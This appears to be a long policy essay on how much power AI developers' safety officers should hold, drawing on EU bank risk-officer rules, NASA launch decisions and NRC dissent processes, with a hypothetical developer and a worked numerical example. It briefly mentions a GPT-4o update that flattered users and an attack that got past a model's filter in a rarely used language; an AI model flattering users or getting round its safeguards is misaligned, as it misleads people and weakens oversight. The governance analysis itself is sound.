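The basic rules are in Article 76 of the EU's 2013 Capital Requirements Directive. The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency that writes guidance for banks and their supervisors, explained them in 2022 in reply to a question from the European Central Bank. According to the EBA, the risk department must be independent of the departments whose risks it controls and actively involved in all material decisions about managing risk. The department can also take its concerns to the directors who supervise management without going through senior managers.

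Article 76 of *Title VII Prudential Supervision* requires those directors to approve the risk officer's removal in advance. Under the same rule, Larkfield's chief executive could not simply replace his safety officer on the 13th and get her successor's signature on the 14th. He would first have to ask the directors, who would presumably want to know why he needed a new officer two days before a launch. Trying to remove her would therefore bring the disagreement to the board even if she had been afraid to raise it herself.

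The GDPR limits the reasons for which an employer may dismiss a data protection officer, while the banking rule limits who may decide to dismiss a bank's risk officer. Directors who agree with the chief executive can still dismiss the risk officer, so her protection depends on their willingness to hear her out. A safety officer would be better protected with both rules than with either one.

A chief executive can also weaken an officer without removing her, for example by moving half her staff to another department, and the removal rule does not obviously cover this. But the EBA's *Consultation Paper on draft amended Guidelines on internal governance* (2025) calls for control departments with "appropriate and sufficient authority, stature and access to the management body", so she could at least complain to the directors that the bank was not meeting its regulator's guidance.

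Smaller banks may give the role to a senior person with other duties if there is no conflict of interest. A 2024 amendment to the directive, reproduced by EU Monitor, defines the heads of risk, compliance and internal audit as the most senior people who effectively manage those departments from day to day. A figurehead with the title would apparently not meet that definition.

### Escalation without a complaint

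Direct access helps only if the officer is willing to use it, and bypassing the chief executive is unpleasant. The EBA's draft therefore includes two routine ways to report bad news upwards.

Under a system of limits, a bank decides in advance how much risk of each kind it will take, and it should have a defined process for escalating and dealing with any breach. The chief risk officer then doesn't have to decide whether a particular breach is worth a dispute.

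The other is regular written reporting. Control departments should report major deficiencies to the management body, with an impact assessment and recommended fixes. The management body should then follow up through a formal procedure. Under Anthropic's policy, by contrast, the officer's refusal to approve a risk report may never reach the board.

An AI developer could adopt similar limits with little effort. Larkfield might require staff to tell a named director the same day about any successful attack on a filter within a week of launch. The director would then have heard about the rarely used language on the 9th, before anyone had taken a position on whether to wait.

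### A veto that stops below the top

Under the EBA's guidelines on internal governance, the risk officer should be senior enough to challenge decisions, including those of the bank's management body. A veto is optional under paragraph 202 of the 2021 version. A bank that "wishes to grant" one should define which decisions it covers, how someone can appeal against it, and what part the management body will play.

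Each of these can determine whether a veto is worth having. If Larkfield's policy covered "new models" but not patches to a safeguard, the chief executive could argue that the only question on the 12th was about a patch. If he could appeal to the board and launch while it deliberated, the veto would hardly delay him. The EBA's sentence does not specify whether a vetoed transaction must wait for the appeal, so each bank has to decide.

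The veto is also limited to decisions made below the management body. In EU banking law, that term covers both the directors who supervise the bank and the people who run it (the management body "in its management function"). A bank can therefore give its risk officer a veto over a lending committee or the head of a product division. She can challenge the top executives and report them to the supervising directors, but she cannot veto their collective decisions.

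This limits how useful the banking model is for AI releases. A bank makes many lending decisions, most of them far below the chief executive, so a veto at those levels can stop many bad loans. An AI developer makes only a few important release decisions a year, and at OpenAI the chief executive or someone he designates makes them. If OpenAI gave its Safety Advisory Group a veto with the same limit, the group might be able to stop a product manager but probably not Sam Altman. For the veto to matter, a developer would have to extend it to the chief executive's decisions and let the chief executive appeal to the board.

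Under the EBA's guidelines on lending, a bank that gives its risk officer a veto over decisions to grant credit should consider giving vetoes to other members of her department too, so that someone can use one at every level below the management body. Otherwise only the risk officer has a veto, and she is busy and sees only the largest loans. The veto applies to "positive credit decisions", so the risk department can stop a loan but cannot force the bank to make one.

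### Why the officer may object but not approve

The European Central Bank asked the EBA about an arrangement supervisors had found in some countries, in which the chief risk officer chaired the committee that approved loans. The committee decided by majority vote. Its other regular members were the head of the team responsible for the customer group and someone from the part of the bank that brought in business. Members of the management board could also attend and vote. The risk officer was personally liable for the lending decisions, and the arrangement had no provision for taking disputes to the chief executive.

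It was a poor bargain for the officer. Her two colleagues could apparently outvote her, and she would still be liable for the loan.

The EBA answered that having a risk officer chair such a committee does not comply with governance rules. Chairing makes her directly responsible for the committee's decisions, which is an operational role, and makes it harder for her to challenge those decisions. She may still be a member of the committee, provided she has no vote in favour of a loan. Her part there is to question proposals, oppose them and, if the bank allows it, block them. Accountability should stay with the business and ultimately with the management body.

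So under banking guidance, a risk officer may veto a decision but not vote in favour of it. A concurrence right would be hard to fit into these rules, since an officer whose signature a loan needs is in effect approving it. The EBA did not have to rule on that, because the question was about a chair with a vote. An officer who can only withhold a signature is less involved in running the business than a committee chair, but the EBA's wording is broad enough to cover both. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves releases jointly with the chief executive and also oversees the company's safety programme, would probably fail the same test if it applied to AI developers.

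The EBA shares the concern raised in *X-FAB*, where the judges did not want a data protection officer to review methods she had chosen herself. The EBA's approach is more helpful to an officer who wants power, because it shows that a regulator can worry about her independence and still let her stop a decision. It is less convincing about when she becomes responsible for the decision. A risk officer who has read the file, sat through the meeting and said nothing will probably be seen as partly responsible for the loan, however her silence is classified under the guidelines.

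Preferring a veto also has a drawback, because a loan goes ahead if the officer stays silent. Banks can tolerate this because one bad loan rarely ruins them. It is more worrying when the decision is whether to release a model that can help someone make a pathogen. A developer might reasonably accept some loss of independence in return for a rule that no model is released until the officer has read the file.

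The European Central Bank's question also matters because it came from outside supervisors who had looked closely enough at individual banks to notice who chaired a committee, and who doubted whether that person could still do her job. The AI Office can ask developers how they allocate responsibility for risk, but it has had enforcement powers only since August 2026.

### New products and changes to old ones

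Approving a new product is the banking decision most like releasing an AI model. The EBA's 2025 draft keeps the existing rules on the risk department's role. A bank should have a written policy for approving new products, approved by its management body. The policy must define what counts as a new product or a significant change, and which departments take part in the decision.

Before the bank decides, the compliance department gives a documented opinion. The risk department contributes "a full and objective assessment" of the risks under various scenarios, including whether the bank's controls might fall short. The decision to launch should name the business unit and the individuals responsible for it. The bank should not start the new activity until it has adequate resources to understand and manage the risks. If Larkfield had no tester who could read the language in which its filter failed,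 a rule like this would delay the launch until it found one.

The EBA's draft gives the risk department a right to be consulted on new products, and a bank can choose to add a veto. The draft says that the department should be "involved in approving" new products, which could mean that its approval is necessary, but the EBA then describes this involvement as input, and its answer about lending committees also supports reading it as consultation. The right is much more detailed than the consultation rights most AI developers have written down.

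The risk department should also have the power to require that a change to an existing product go through the full approval process. That power would have helped in several of the disputed AI releases. In the dispute over whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review, for example, a reviewer with this power could have insisted on one without having to settle what the lawyers had said. She would still have needed to know that the update existed. The EBA addresses this too, at least on paper, by giving the risk department a clear overview of the rollout of new products and significant changes across the bank.

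The assessment should draw on expert judgement as well as test results. The EBA gives banks similar advice about risk models, because a model may show very high returns by leaving out some of the risks. OpenAI ran into a similar problem in April 2025, when trial users liked an update to GPT-4o partly because it flattered them. An officer with a duty to look for what the numbers omit can better answer a manager who points to good results.

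### The revision of November 2026

The EBA consulted on its revised guidelines from 7 August to 7 November 2025, and many of the replies came from banks and their trade associations. The final version, now issued, replaces the 2021 guidelines and applies from two months after the EBA has published it in all EU languages, according to *European Banking Authority Publishes Final Revised Guidelines On Internal Governance* (2026), an article published by the law firm A&O Shearman on 25 November. The article's list of key changes does not include the risk officer's veto, so the optional rule has probably survived.

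The most relevant change is that each senior manager must have an individual statement of roles and duties, and the bank must keep a map showing how these fit together. The map should include reporting lines and information on how the bank reaches decisions. The management body approves it, and supervisors can ask to see it. The EBA dropped a longer list of compulsory contents after complaints that its draft was too prescriptive.

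With a map of this kind, outsiders could answer several questions about AI developers that they cannot answer now. If OpenAI had to document for a regulator who makes each safety determination and who can stop it, it could not simply write that determinations "may be reviewed" with its advisory group.

The guidelines are not legally binding, but firms must make every effort to comply, and the directive they are based on is law. Usually, no regulator reads an AI company's safety framework together with a statute that protects the safety officer's job.

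### Why comparing banks would not isolate the veto

A correlation between powerful risk officers and smaller bank losses would be interesting, but it could not show what effect the veto has. Banks can be compared in this way because the veto is optional.

Cautious directors tend to appoint a strong risk officer, give her access to the board, pay for a large risk department and turn down risky business themselves. If their bank does well in a crisis, the reason may be the directors' caution, and the officer's veto may have added nothing. The opposite bias can also occur, because a bank that has just suffered heavy losses may strengthen its risk department, which would make powerful risk officers appear to be associated with bad loans.

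Even if these problems could be solved, the effect of any one right would be hard to isolate because the rights come together. A study might find that banks do better when the officer reports to the board, but such an officer may also have more staff and a bigger salary, with or without a veto. Counting vetoes would not help much, because a lending team that expects a veto may never submit the loan.

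Records of individual decisions would be more informative. A bank could compare the loans that management made over its risk officer's objections with similar loans that she accepted. If the ones she opposed defaulted much more often, her objections helped predict defaults, and a veto would have prevented those losses, though it would also have given up the profit on the opposed loans that were repaid. Banks make enough loans for this comparison to be feasible, but AI developers release few models, and the disasters that worry their safety officers are expected to be very rare, so a developer could wait decades for comparable evidence.

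### When the chief executive wants the risk

Suppose a bank's chief executive wants the bank to hold €4 billion of bonds from several heavily indebted governments, but its limit is €2 billion. The risk officer thinks that the governments will probably repay, but that if the bonds fall in price first, the bank's lenders will demand more cash than it has.

If a trader had proposed the purchase, the chief risk officer could have stopped it with her veto. But the chief executive is proposing it, and he asks the management body to raise the limit, a decision she cannot veto. She needs access to the supervising directors before they vote, and enough time to show them how quickly the cash could run out. They may listen and still side with the chief executive, who has made the bank a lot of money.

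The chief risk officer's protection from removal matters most after the directors have overruled her. Three months later, he wants to raise the €4 billion limit to €6 billion. This would be easier with a different risk officer, so he asks the directors to approve a replacement. They may by now regard her as an obstacle. The law allows them to remove her, but they must take responsibility for the decision.

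A concurrence right over any increase in the limit would stop the purchase if the directors could not override it and the chief executive could not replace her. No bank is likely to grant such a right, and the EBA's guidance leaves ultimate responsibility with the management body. More realistically, the directors could attach conditions when they first overrule her, requiring the bank to hold a certain amount of cash against the bonds and to bring the position back to them if its price falls by a set amount. Those conditions would still apply under her successor.

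The chief risk officer could also go to the bank's supervisor. The EBA expects supervisors to have channels for staff to report breaches of the rules, and expects banks to protect people who report breaches internally. But a large position that the management body has properly approved may not break any rule. Similarly, a safety officer might have no breach to report if the board approved a dangerous release under the company's own framework.

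## NASA launch decisions: engineers who refused to agree

NASA is more like an AI developer than a bank is. Its senior officials make a few large launch decisions a year, and a mistake can kill people. It also has a long history of engineers refusing to agree to launches. In 1986 the officials who launched the space shuttle Challenger never heard that engineers had objected. In 2006 the head of NASA went ahead with a launch even though he knew that his safety chief and chief engineer had both refused to agree to it.

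### The night before Challenger

The contractor Morton Thiokol made the shuttle's two solid rocket boosters. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in each booster, and NASA classed the seal as a part whose failure could destroy the shuttle. Hot gas had damaged the rings or leaked past the first one on several flights. NASA placed a constraint on further launches in July 1985. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, waived it for six flights in a row.

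Before each launch, contractors certified in writing that their parts were ready. Managers at each NASA centre then reviewed the certificates and passed them to Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, and finally to Jesse Moore, the head of space flight at headquarters. The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident, found no mention of the O-ring problem in Challenger's readiness papers.

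On 27 January 1986, the forecast for the next morning's launch was 26°F (-3°C). The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and that flight had the worst leak. On a conference call that evening, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F. Joe Kilminster, who signed Thiokol's readiness papers, said he could not recommend a launch.

The NASA managers on the call objected. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" at the recommendation, but added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy said that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a flight, after 24 successful ones, and that under it the shuttle might not fly until April. The evidence was mixed, because gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, answered that the cold flight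 had leaked far more. But he had no data to quantify the danger and could say only that the cold was "away from goodness". OpenAI's testers were in a similar position when all they could report was that a GPT-4o update felt slightly off.

Thiokol's team asked for five minutes to talk privately and took thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept objecting until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the senior manager present, then told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision, and Kilminster went back on the line to recommend a launch. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's boss, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Challenger broke apart shortly after launch the next morning, killing all seven people aboard.

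### Who could have stopped the launch

| Who | Their say that night | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Thiokol's engineers | Consultation, through their own managers | Advised against the launch |
| Thiokol's managers | In practice, concurrence | Refused, then agreed |
| Mulloy and Reinartz | Could settle the issue or pass it up | Settled it |
| Aldrich and Moore | Decided whether to launch | Never heard of the objection |

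Thiokol had a powerful right, since Hardy would not have launched without its agreement. But the managers who held this right had a major customer to please. The Rogers Commission concluded that they reversed their position at Marshall's urging, against their engineers' views, to accommodate that customer. Mason denied that the pressure had much effect on him.

Lund gave a different explanation. He said Thiokol had always had to prove to Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that evening its managers were trying to prove that the motor would fail, and they couldn't. Hardly any adviser can meet that standard. Nobody should approve a launch with a one in five chance of killing the crew, even though its opponents can't prove that it will fail.

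A concurrence right for the engineers would probably have stopped the launch, because Boisjoly and Thompson never changed their minds. It is less certain that a veto would have stopped it. Boisjoly might have used one, since he had argued for hours, but he also believed that managers had the right to decide after hearing an engineer's advice, and he had given up by the time Reinartz asked for objections.

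The objection could also have gone higher. After an earlier call that day, Reinartz's deputy, Judson Lovingood, advised him to alert Aldrich, but Reinartz decided not to. At about 11:30 that night Mulloy phoned Aldrich about the booster recovery ships and did not mention the seals. At 5 the next morning he told Marshall's director, William Lucas, that Thiokol had raised a concern about the cold and they had resolved it. Lucas told neither Aldrich nor Moore.

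Mulloy said in his defence that no launch rule had been broken and that managers at his level settled many problems without involving Aldrich. Handling problems this way is sensible in a large programme, but it let the people who had won the argument decide whether anyone else heard about it.

The commissioners thought it highly unlikely that the senior officials would have launched if they had known all the facts. The launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that he would not have. People say such things more readily after a disaster, which weakens this evidence somewhat. But a rule that sent all serious objections to Moore would at least have made him decide whether to launch despite them.

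### The case for a separate technical authority

The Rogers Commission recommended an independent safety office with direct authority across NASA. Seventeen years after Challenger, a piece of foam broke off the fuel tank of the shuttle Columbia during launch and hit the shuttle's wing. Columbia broke up on its return, killing its crew of seven. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that NASA had set up the safety office after Challenger but had never given it the independence or authority the commission wanted.

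The office already had a formal say in launches because it signed each shuttle's certificate of flight readiness. But safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for most of their funding, and each programme decided how much safety work to buy. One official held four overlapping roles and had to give headquarters an independent assessment of his own activities. In meetings, programme managers almost always had more information and better analysis than the safety staff, who were largely silent while Columbia was in orbit.

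Engineers who worried about damage to Columbia's wing asked for images of it. Managers refused, so the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the images that could have shown it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recognised this as the reverse of what a safe organisation does, which is to require proof that the shuttle is safe.

In 2002 a task force proposed giving an independent safety body one of "three keys" to a launch, with NASA and the main contractor holding the other two. That would have been a concurrence right. The Board called the idea imperfect but agreed that an independent body should be able to shut down launch preparations.

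The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended a technical authority with much more than final sign-off on launches. The authority would set the shuttle's technical standards, have the sole power to waive them, decide what counted as an anomaly, and independently verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

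Under that arrangement, Mulloy could not have waived the constraint on the O-rings six times, and his project could not have decided that damage to them was not an anomaly. Aldrich said that decision was why reports of the damage had not reached him through the usual system.

The same idea would help Larkfield's safety officer. Suppose she had authority over a rule that engineers must rerun every attack after patching a filter. On the 12th the chief executive would have to ask her to waive the rule and show why the launch was safe without the re-test. Under a consultation right, she has to ask for a delay and justify it.

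The Board pointed to organisations that already separated technical authority from responsibility for schedules and budgets. The US Navy's nuclear programme had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The Aerospace Corporation, a research centre, independently checks Air Force rockets before launch. The launches it checked had a failure rate of 2.9%, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. These figures do not isolate the effect of independence, because the rockets, budgets and missions may have differed too. A better argument for separation is that a manager who will miss a deadline by enforcing a safety standard has an incentive to waive it, so someone else should make that decision.

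### What NASA adopted

NASA now has three kinds of technical authority: engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health and medical. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* traces the system to a recommendation by the Columbia Accident Investigation Board. Individuals at several levels of the agency hold this authority, and some safety matters require their concurrence.

Managers must also take responsibility for the risk that remains. NASA's risk management directive, *NPR 8000.4C*, requires formal processes for accepting risk, with accountability that is "clear, transparent, and definitive". A waiver that senior managers never hear about would be hard to reconcile with that requirement.

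Anyone who disagrees with a decision can raise a Formal Dissent. According to NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023), the person must have a substantive disagreement, believe the decision is not in NASA's best interests, and think the issue important enough to need a timely decision by higher management. The technical authorities guide the dissent through the process, and it can rise level by level to the administrator, who heads the agency. Until 2020 NASA called this a Dissenting Opinion. Under an earlier version, described in NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs*, the dissenter had to ask specifically for the objection to be recorded and resolved.

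Some of Marshall's own engineers shared Thiokol's doubts in 1986. Under a process like this, one of them could have taken the objection to someone above Reinartz, but would have had only a few hours and would have needed the nerve to do so.

A technical authority who refuses to concur can force a decision up to someone more senior, but the administrator can still overrule everyone. A bank's risk officer with an optional veto is similarly limited, because she cannot block the management body.

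NASA's version is also less independent than the one the Board wanted. An early training document, NASA's *Technical Authority Process*, let programme managers approve the appointment of some engineering authorities. With certain safeguards, such an authority could also manage a project's systems engineering. NASA considered this compatible with the principle that nobody should grade their own work, but someone who helps to run a project seems likely to have some connection to its schedule.

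### STS-121: two recorded refusals

In June 2006 NASA was preparing the shuttle Discovery for mission STS-121. The fuel tank had 34 ice-frost ramps, foam covers that stopped ice from forming on its brackets, and pieces of them could still break off during launch. Engineers thought no piece would weigh more than 0.2 pounds (about 90 grams), but they could not prove it.

NASA had tried to redesign the ramps. Spaceflight Now reported that a large chunk of the new design blew off in a wind tunnel, while the old design shed only a little foam. Replacing the ramps therefore meant waiting until someone developed a design that worked.

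Many engineers wanted to classify the danger as "probable/catastrophic". This meant that foam from the ramps would probably cause a catastrophe at some point in the shuttle's remaining 17 flights, not that it would probably do so on Discovery's next flight (Harwood, 2006, *Debate still rages about shuttle fuel tank foam risks*). A propulsion group drawn from three NASA centres also called the risk unacceptable, according to NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006).

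At the flight readiness review, safety chief Bryan O'Connor and chief engineer Chris Scolese voted "no-go" and declined to concur on the certificate. Administrator Mike Griffin cleared the launch anyway. Spaceflight Now reported that it would be the first shuttle flight with a system formally classed as an unacceptable risk.

Harwood (2006) reported in *Safety chief, top engineer discuss shuttle decision* that Griffin did not accept the "probable/catastrophic" rating. He also relied on NASA's ability to inspect the shuttle in orbit. The White House wanted NASA to finish the International Space Station and retire the shuttle by 2010, and Griffin said that meeting this deadline would require taking "some programmatic risks".

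O'Connor and Scolese thought NASA should redesign the ramps first. But in a joint statement quoted by NASA (2006), they said they believed the crew could return safely. They saw the risk as one to the vehicle, because if foam damaged Discovery, the astronauts could shelter in the space station until another shuttle fetched them. *Opposition to flight hinges on risk to shuttle, not crew* (Harwood, 2006) reports that they added handwritten notes to the certificate saying they did not oppose Griffin's decision. They took their objection no further, and NASA had nobody above Griffin to hear it.

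The engineers could give a more exact opinion because their refusal did not block the launch. If the launch had required their concurrence, they would have had to either ground the shuttle over a risk to hardware or sign a certificate they disagreed with. Some officials in that position would sign, and the administrator would then think they agreed when they had doubts.

The refuge on the space station also made it easier for them to accept being overruled. Larkfield's safety officer has no equivalent. If someone used the model to make a pathogen, she could not move the people at risk to safety while engineers fixed the filter.

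Griffin was better informed than Moore had been in 1986, because he knew who objected, why, and what they wanted him to do instead. The refusals were widely reported, so he also had to defend his choice in public. An AI company that kept its safety officer's refusal private would not face that pressure.

### Why the safe landing proves little

Discovery launched on 4 July 2006 and returned safely. A safe landing was likely even if O'Connor and Scolese had judged the risk correctly, so the outcome does not show that Griffin was right.

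Suppose "probable" meant a 50% chance of losing a shuttle to this foam over 17 flights. If the risk is the same each time, that is about 4% per flight, so Discovery had a 96% chance of avoiding such a loss. If Griffin thought the risk was only 0.5% per flight, that chance was 99.5%. One safe flight barely distinguishes these estimates. Someone who found them equally plausible before the launch should afterwards have put about 49% on the higher risk estimate. Even 17 safe flights in a row would happen half the time if that estimate were true.

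The foam lost in flight would be better evidence of whether the engineers were right than the safe landing, because a large piece that narrowly missed the shuttle would support their concerns even though everyone came home. NASA had learned this from the Challenger and Columbia accidents. Mulloy had cited 24 successful flights in the argument over launching Challenger, and managers before Columbia had come to treat foam strikes as a maintenance problem because earlier shuttles had survived them.

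Whether Griffin decided well depends on what he knew in June, including how likely the foam was to destroy the shuttle and how much a delay would set back the space station. Reasonable people could disagree about that both before and after the launch. Similarly, if an AI developer overrules its safety officer and the launch goes without incident, it should be slow to conclude that she was too cautious.

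### Non-concurrence at the nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees civilian nuclear power, gives a similar right to much more junior staff. An employee who helped write or review a draft document can formally refuse to concur with it. The refusal informs the decision but does not block it, and the NRC describes its purpose as ensuring that a differing view is "heard, understood, and considered".

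The NRC must give a formal written reply when an employee files the form refusing to agree, according to *Fission Stories #194*, a blog post by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticises the agency. An employee who finds the reply unsatisfactory can start a separate process called a Differing Professional Opinion, which is also open to staff who had no part in the document.

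At Larkfield, this would let the tester who found the gap in the filter refuse to agree to the safety assessment, even if the safety officer had approved it. Her managers would have to answer her in writing. Boisjoly had no such right in 1986, when Thiokol's managers wrote the final recommendation without asking him to contribute.

NRC staff have not used the process much. An agency poster charts filings from 2007 to 2019 on a scale that stops at 25 a year. Low numbers could mean that staff settle most disagreements informally, as the NRC encourages, or that they are afraid to file.

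Surveys give some support to the second explanation. *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, compiles figures showing that 53% of staff said their co-workers would not use non-concurrence to raise a safety concern, and only 15% would be willing to use a Differing Professional Opinion. The first figure is based on staff's views of their colleagues, so it measures the reputation of the process better than anyone's own intentions. But in 2015, 13% of staff said fear of reprisal would stop them from disclosing a suspected violation of law, and that share had risen every year since 2010.

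People who had started a Differing Professional Opinion were more negative still. According to Utility Dive, an internal NRC study reported that everyone who answered a 2016 survey of these employees felt excluded from work activities and passed over for advancement. The respondents may have been only a handful of people, and those with a grievance are more likely to reply. The survey did not cover non-concurrence. An NRC spokesman said the agency strongly believed in letting staff speak up without fear of negative consequences.

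The NRC prohibits retaliation against people who use any of these processes. The inspector general's *Audit of NRC's Non-Concurrence Process* recommended that managers define their expectations for the process and explain them clearly to staff. The agency has since reviewed its procedures and drafted changes to address the most common complaints. The survey results are about a decade old, so trust may have improved, but dissent and concurrence were among the main subjects of the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025).

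A ban on retaliation works best against open punishment, such as dismissal. It is much harder to enforce when the penalty is a dull assignment or a promotion that goes to someone else. Anonymity would not solve this, since only a few people review each document and their managers know who they are.

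## The arguments for advice, joint approval and veto, with a worked example

Proposals for AI developers range from giving safety staff a recognised role in challenging management to having an independent board take the release decision away from the chief executive. Most explain what power safety staff should have, but few cover how that power would change who gets the job, how hard they work and what colleagues tell them.

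### Proposals for AI developers

The mildest proposal is a right to argue with management. Stelling and colleagues scored companies' safety frameworks partly on whether the company had designated people who can "advise and challenge management on decisions involving risk". A company could apparently meet this criterion without letting its advisers block anything. Amazon scored 10% on it. Its senior leaders review the tests of a model's safeguards as part of a "go/no-go decision", but nobody has the job of disagreeing with them under its framework.

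In *OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework: Praise & Recommendations*, a forum post about the first version of the framework, Akash (2024) wanted the chair of the Safety Advisory Group and the head of the Preparedness team each to have a veto over both development and deployment. Akash argued that if the chief executive thinks a model is safe but one of these two thinks it has an unacceptably high chance of causing a catastrophe, that is a good reason not to go ahead.

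The proposal builds on Mowshowitz's worry, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, that the company's structure "does not contain veto points". He was glad that the board could reverse a decision, because this gave directors an option other than firing the chief executive. But he asked how directors would stay informed and whether they would feel able to use the power. Akash does not specify who would appoint the two veto-holders or whether the board could override them. OpenAI did not adopt the proposal, and its advisory group still only makes recommendations.

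*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, proposes taking the decision away from management entirely, but only for internal deployment. An Internal Deployment Team of technical and governance staff would test each highly advanced system, limit its use and write a report. An independent Overseeing Board would then decide whether the company's staff may use the system, who gets access and for what purpose. The board could ask outside experts for help if it was unsure.

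Stix and colleagues prefer a board of outsiders because outsiders have fewer conflicts of interest. For systems that raise national security concerns, the members could come from government agencies. A developer could use the same design for public releases. But the board would also audit how staff use the systems it had approved, so it would face the conflict between approving and monitoring that troubled the judges in *X-FAB*. Stix and colleagues also warn that an outside board is only as strong as its protection from being disbanded or overruled, citing what happened to OpenAI's earlier board.

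Schuett's proposal, the three lines model, doesn't settle what happens when the safety officer and the business disagree. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists protocols for deployment decisions among the field's unsolved problems, along with how developers could apply their risk acceptance criteria consistently enough for outsiders to compare them. The paper notes that researchers have recommended safety cases as a key input to deployment decisions. A good safety case would narrow many disputes, but a safety officer and a chief executive can still disagree after reading the same one.

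### The selection objection

A reader replied to Akash that a veto was "quite possibly a good idea", but less obviously so than it seems, because a company will choose a different person for a post that carries a veto. That person might have less understanding, independence or caution than the adviser the company would otherwise have chosen. The reader would rather have an officer who spots problems and must persuade people than one who can veto but spots nothing.

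This guess about incentives is plausible, though the reader offers no evidence for it. Larkfield's chief executive can accept a very alert adviser because he can always overrule her. If her objection could cancel a launch, he might prefer a candidate known for being pragmatic, and could choose one in good faith.

### A hundred invented releases

To see how much the objection matters, suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 100 candidate releases are unsafe. An alert officer flags 8 of the unsafe releases and 9 of the 90 safe ones. A more compliant officer flags only the cases that are hard to ignore, which include 5 unsafe releases and, on average, 4.5 safe ones.

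| Arrangement | Unsafe models that go out | Safe models that wait |
|---|---|---|
| No safety officer | 10 | 0 |
| Alert officer with a veto | 2 | 9 |
| Alert adviser whom the chief executive follows half the time | 6 | 4.5 |
| Compliant officer with a veto | 5 | 4.5 |

If the alert officer would get the job either way, the case for a veto is strong. Her veto stops four more unsafe models than her advice does, but it also holds back 4.5 more safe ones. The veto is better if releasing an unsafe model does more than 1.125 times as much harm as holding back a safe one, which is clearly true of models that could help someone kill thousands of people.

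If the veto would go to the compliant officer instead, whether it is safer than advice depends on how often the chief executive follows the alert adviser's warnings. The adviser warns about 8 unsafe models and the compliant officer would veto 5, so the adviser stops more only if the chief executive follows more than 62.5% of those warnings. At 50%, the compliant officer stops one more unsafe model than the adviser and holds back no more safe ones. So even if the selection objection is right about who gets the job, advice isn't necessarily safer.

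The threshold rises with the number of unsafe models the veto-holder catches. If she caught only 2 of the 10, the alert adviser would need to win more than 25% of the time, and if she caught 7, more than 87.5%.

The outcome also depends on which warnings the chief executive follows. Suppose he follows 8 of the alert adviser's 17. If he has good judgment, he might follow 6 real warnings and 2 false alarms, and so release 4 unsafe models and delay only 2 safe ones. Both numbers are lower than with the compliant veto-holder. But a chief executive who overrules his adviser whenever a launch is especially valuable could do much worse, because the most valuable models may also be the most dangerous. If he followed 2 real warnings and 6 false alarms, he would release 8 unsafe models.

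Joint approval has the same results as a veto as long as the officer always answers. Suppose the alert officer is too busy to look at 10 of the 100 models, and 1 of those 10 is unsafe. Under a veto, all ten launch unread, and in total 2.8 unsafe models go out and 8.1 safe ones wait. Under joint approval, only 1.8 unsafe models go out, but 17.1 safe ones wait. Joint approval therefore stops one more unsafe model and delays nine more safe ones, though most of those delays might end as soon as she had time to read the file.

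Akash proposed two veto-holders. If both were alert and their mistakes were unrelated, only 0.4 unsafe models would be released, while 17.1 safe ones would be delayed. In practice, they would read many of the same reports and miss many of the same problems, so a second veto would add less safety than it does in this calculation.

The selection objection also depends on who appoints the officer, and is strongest when the chief executive picks the person who is supposed to restrain him. If the board appoints her, and the chief executive can't remove her without the board's consent, he has much less chance to choose someone compliant. Directors may also want a pragmatic officer, but they don't have to defend the launch date.

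An influential adviser would face the same selection pressure. If the chief executive followed 90% of her advice, she would be nearly as inconvenient as a veto-holder, so he would have nearly as much reason to avoid hiring her. He may therefore hire an alert adviser because he expects to ignore her. Some of the most capable candidates might also refuse a post that only let them make recommendations.

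### Why a chief executive discounts advice

The example treats the share of advice that the chief executive follows as a fixed number. Economic theory suggests that this share depends on how much his aims differ from the officer's. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled an informed person who sends a message to a decision-maker, whose choice affects them both. When the two want different things, the informed person reports only the range in which the truth lies. Under certain assumptions, the messages become more useful as their aims become more similar.

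Suppose Larkfield's officer would hold back any model with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster, while the chief executive would accept anything up to 1 in 100. She estimates a new model's risk at 1 in 300. If she tells him that, he will launch it, so she is tempted to say 1 in 50. He knows this and stops trusting her exact figures. He may still believe a vaguer statement, such as that the risk is high.

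This makes the 62.5% threshold harder to reach. The stricter the officer's standards are compared with the chief executive's, the more he will suspect her of exaggerating. An alert officer isn't necessarily stricter, since she may just be better at finding flaws, but he may not be able to tell the difference. Test results that he can check himself would help.

Release is usually a yes-or-no decision, and *Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2014) shows that this changes the problem of using biased advice. The adviser in the paper leans towards accepting projects, but with the labels reversed, the same model applies to an officer who leans towards holding models back. If the decision-maker has no information of his own and would launch if he received no advice, he either always follows the officer or always ignores her, depending on how biased she is.

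By that logic, it is odd for the chief executive in the example to follow half of the warnings. Of the 17 models that the alert officer flags, 8 are unsafe. If the chief executive has no other information and values all launches equally, he should follow every warning if he thinks releasing an unsafe model is more than 1.125 times as bad as holding back a safe one, and none if he thinks it is less bad than that. If he follows half, he must know something that the officer doesn't, or be weighing something else, such as the value of a particular launch. If he had to write down his reasons, the board could see which of these explained his decisions.

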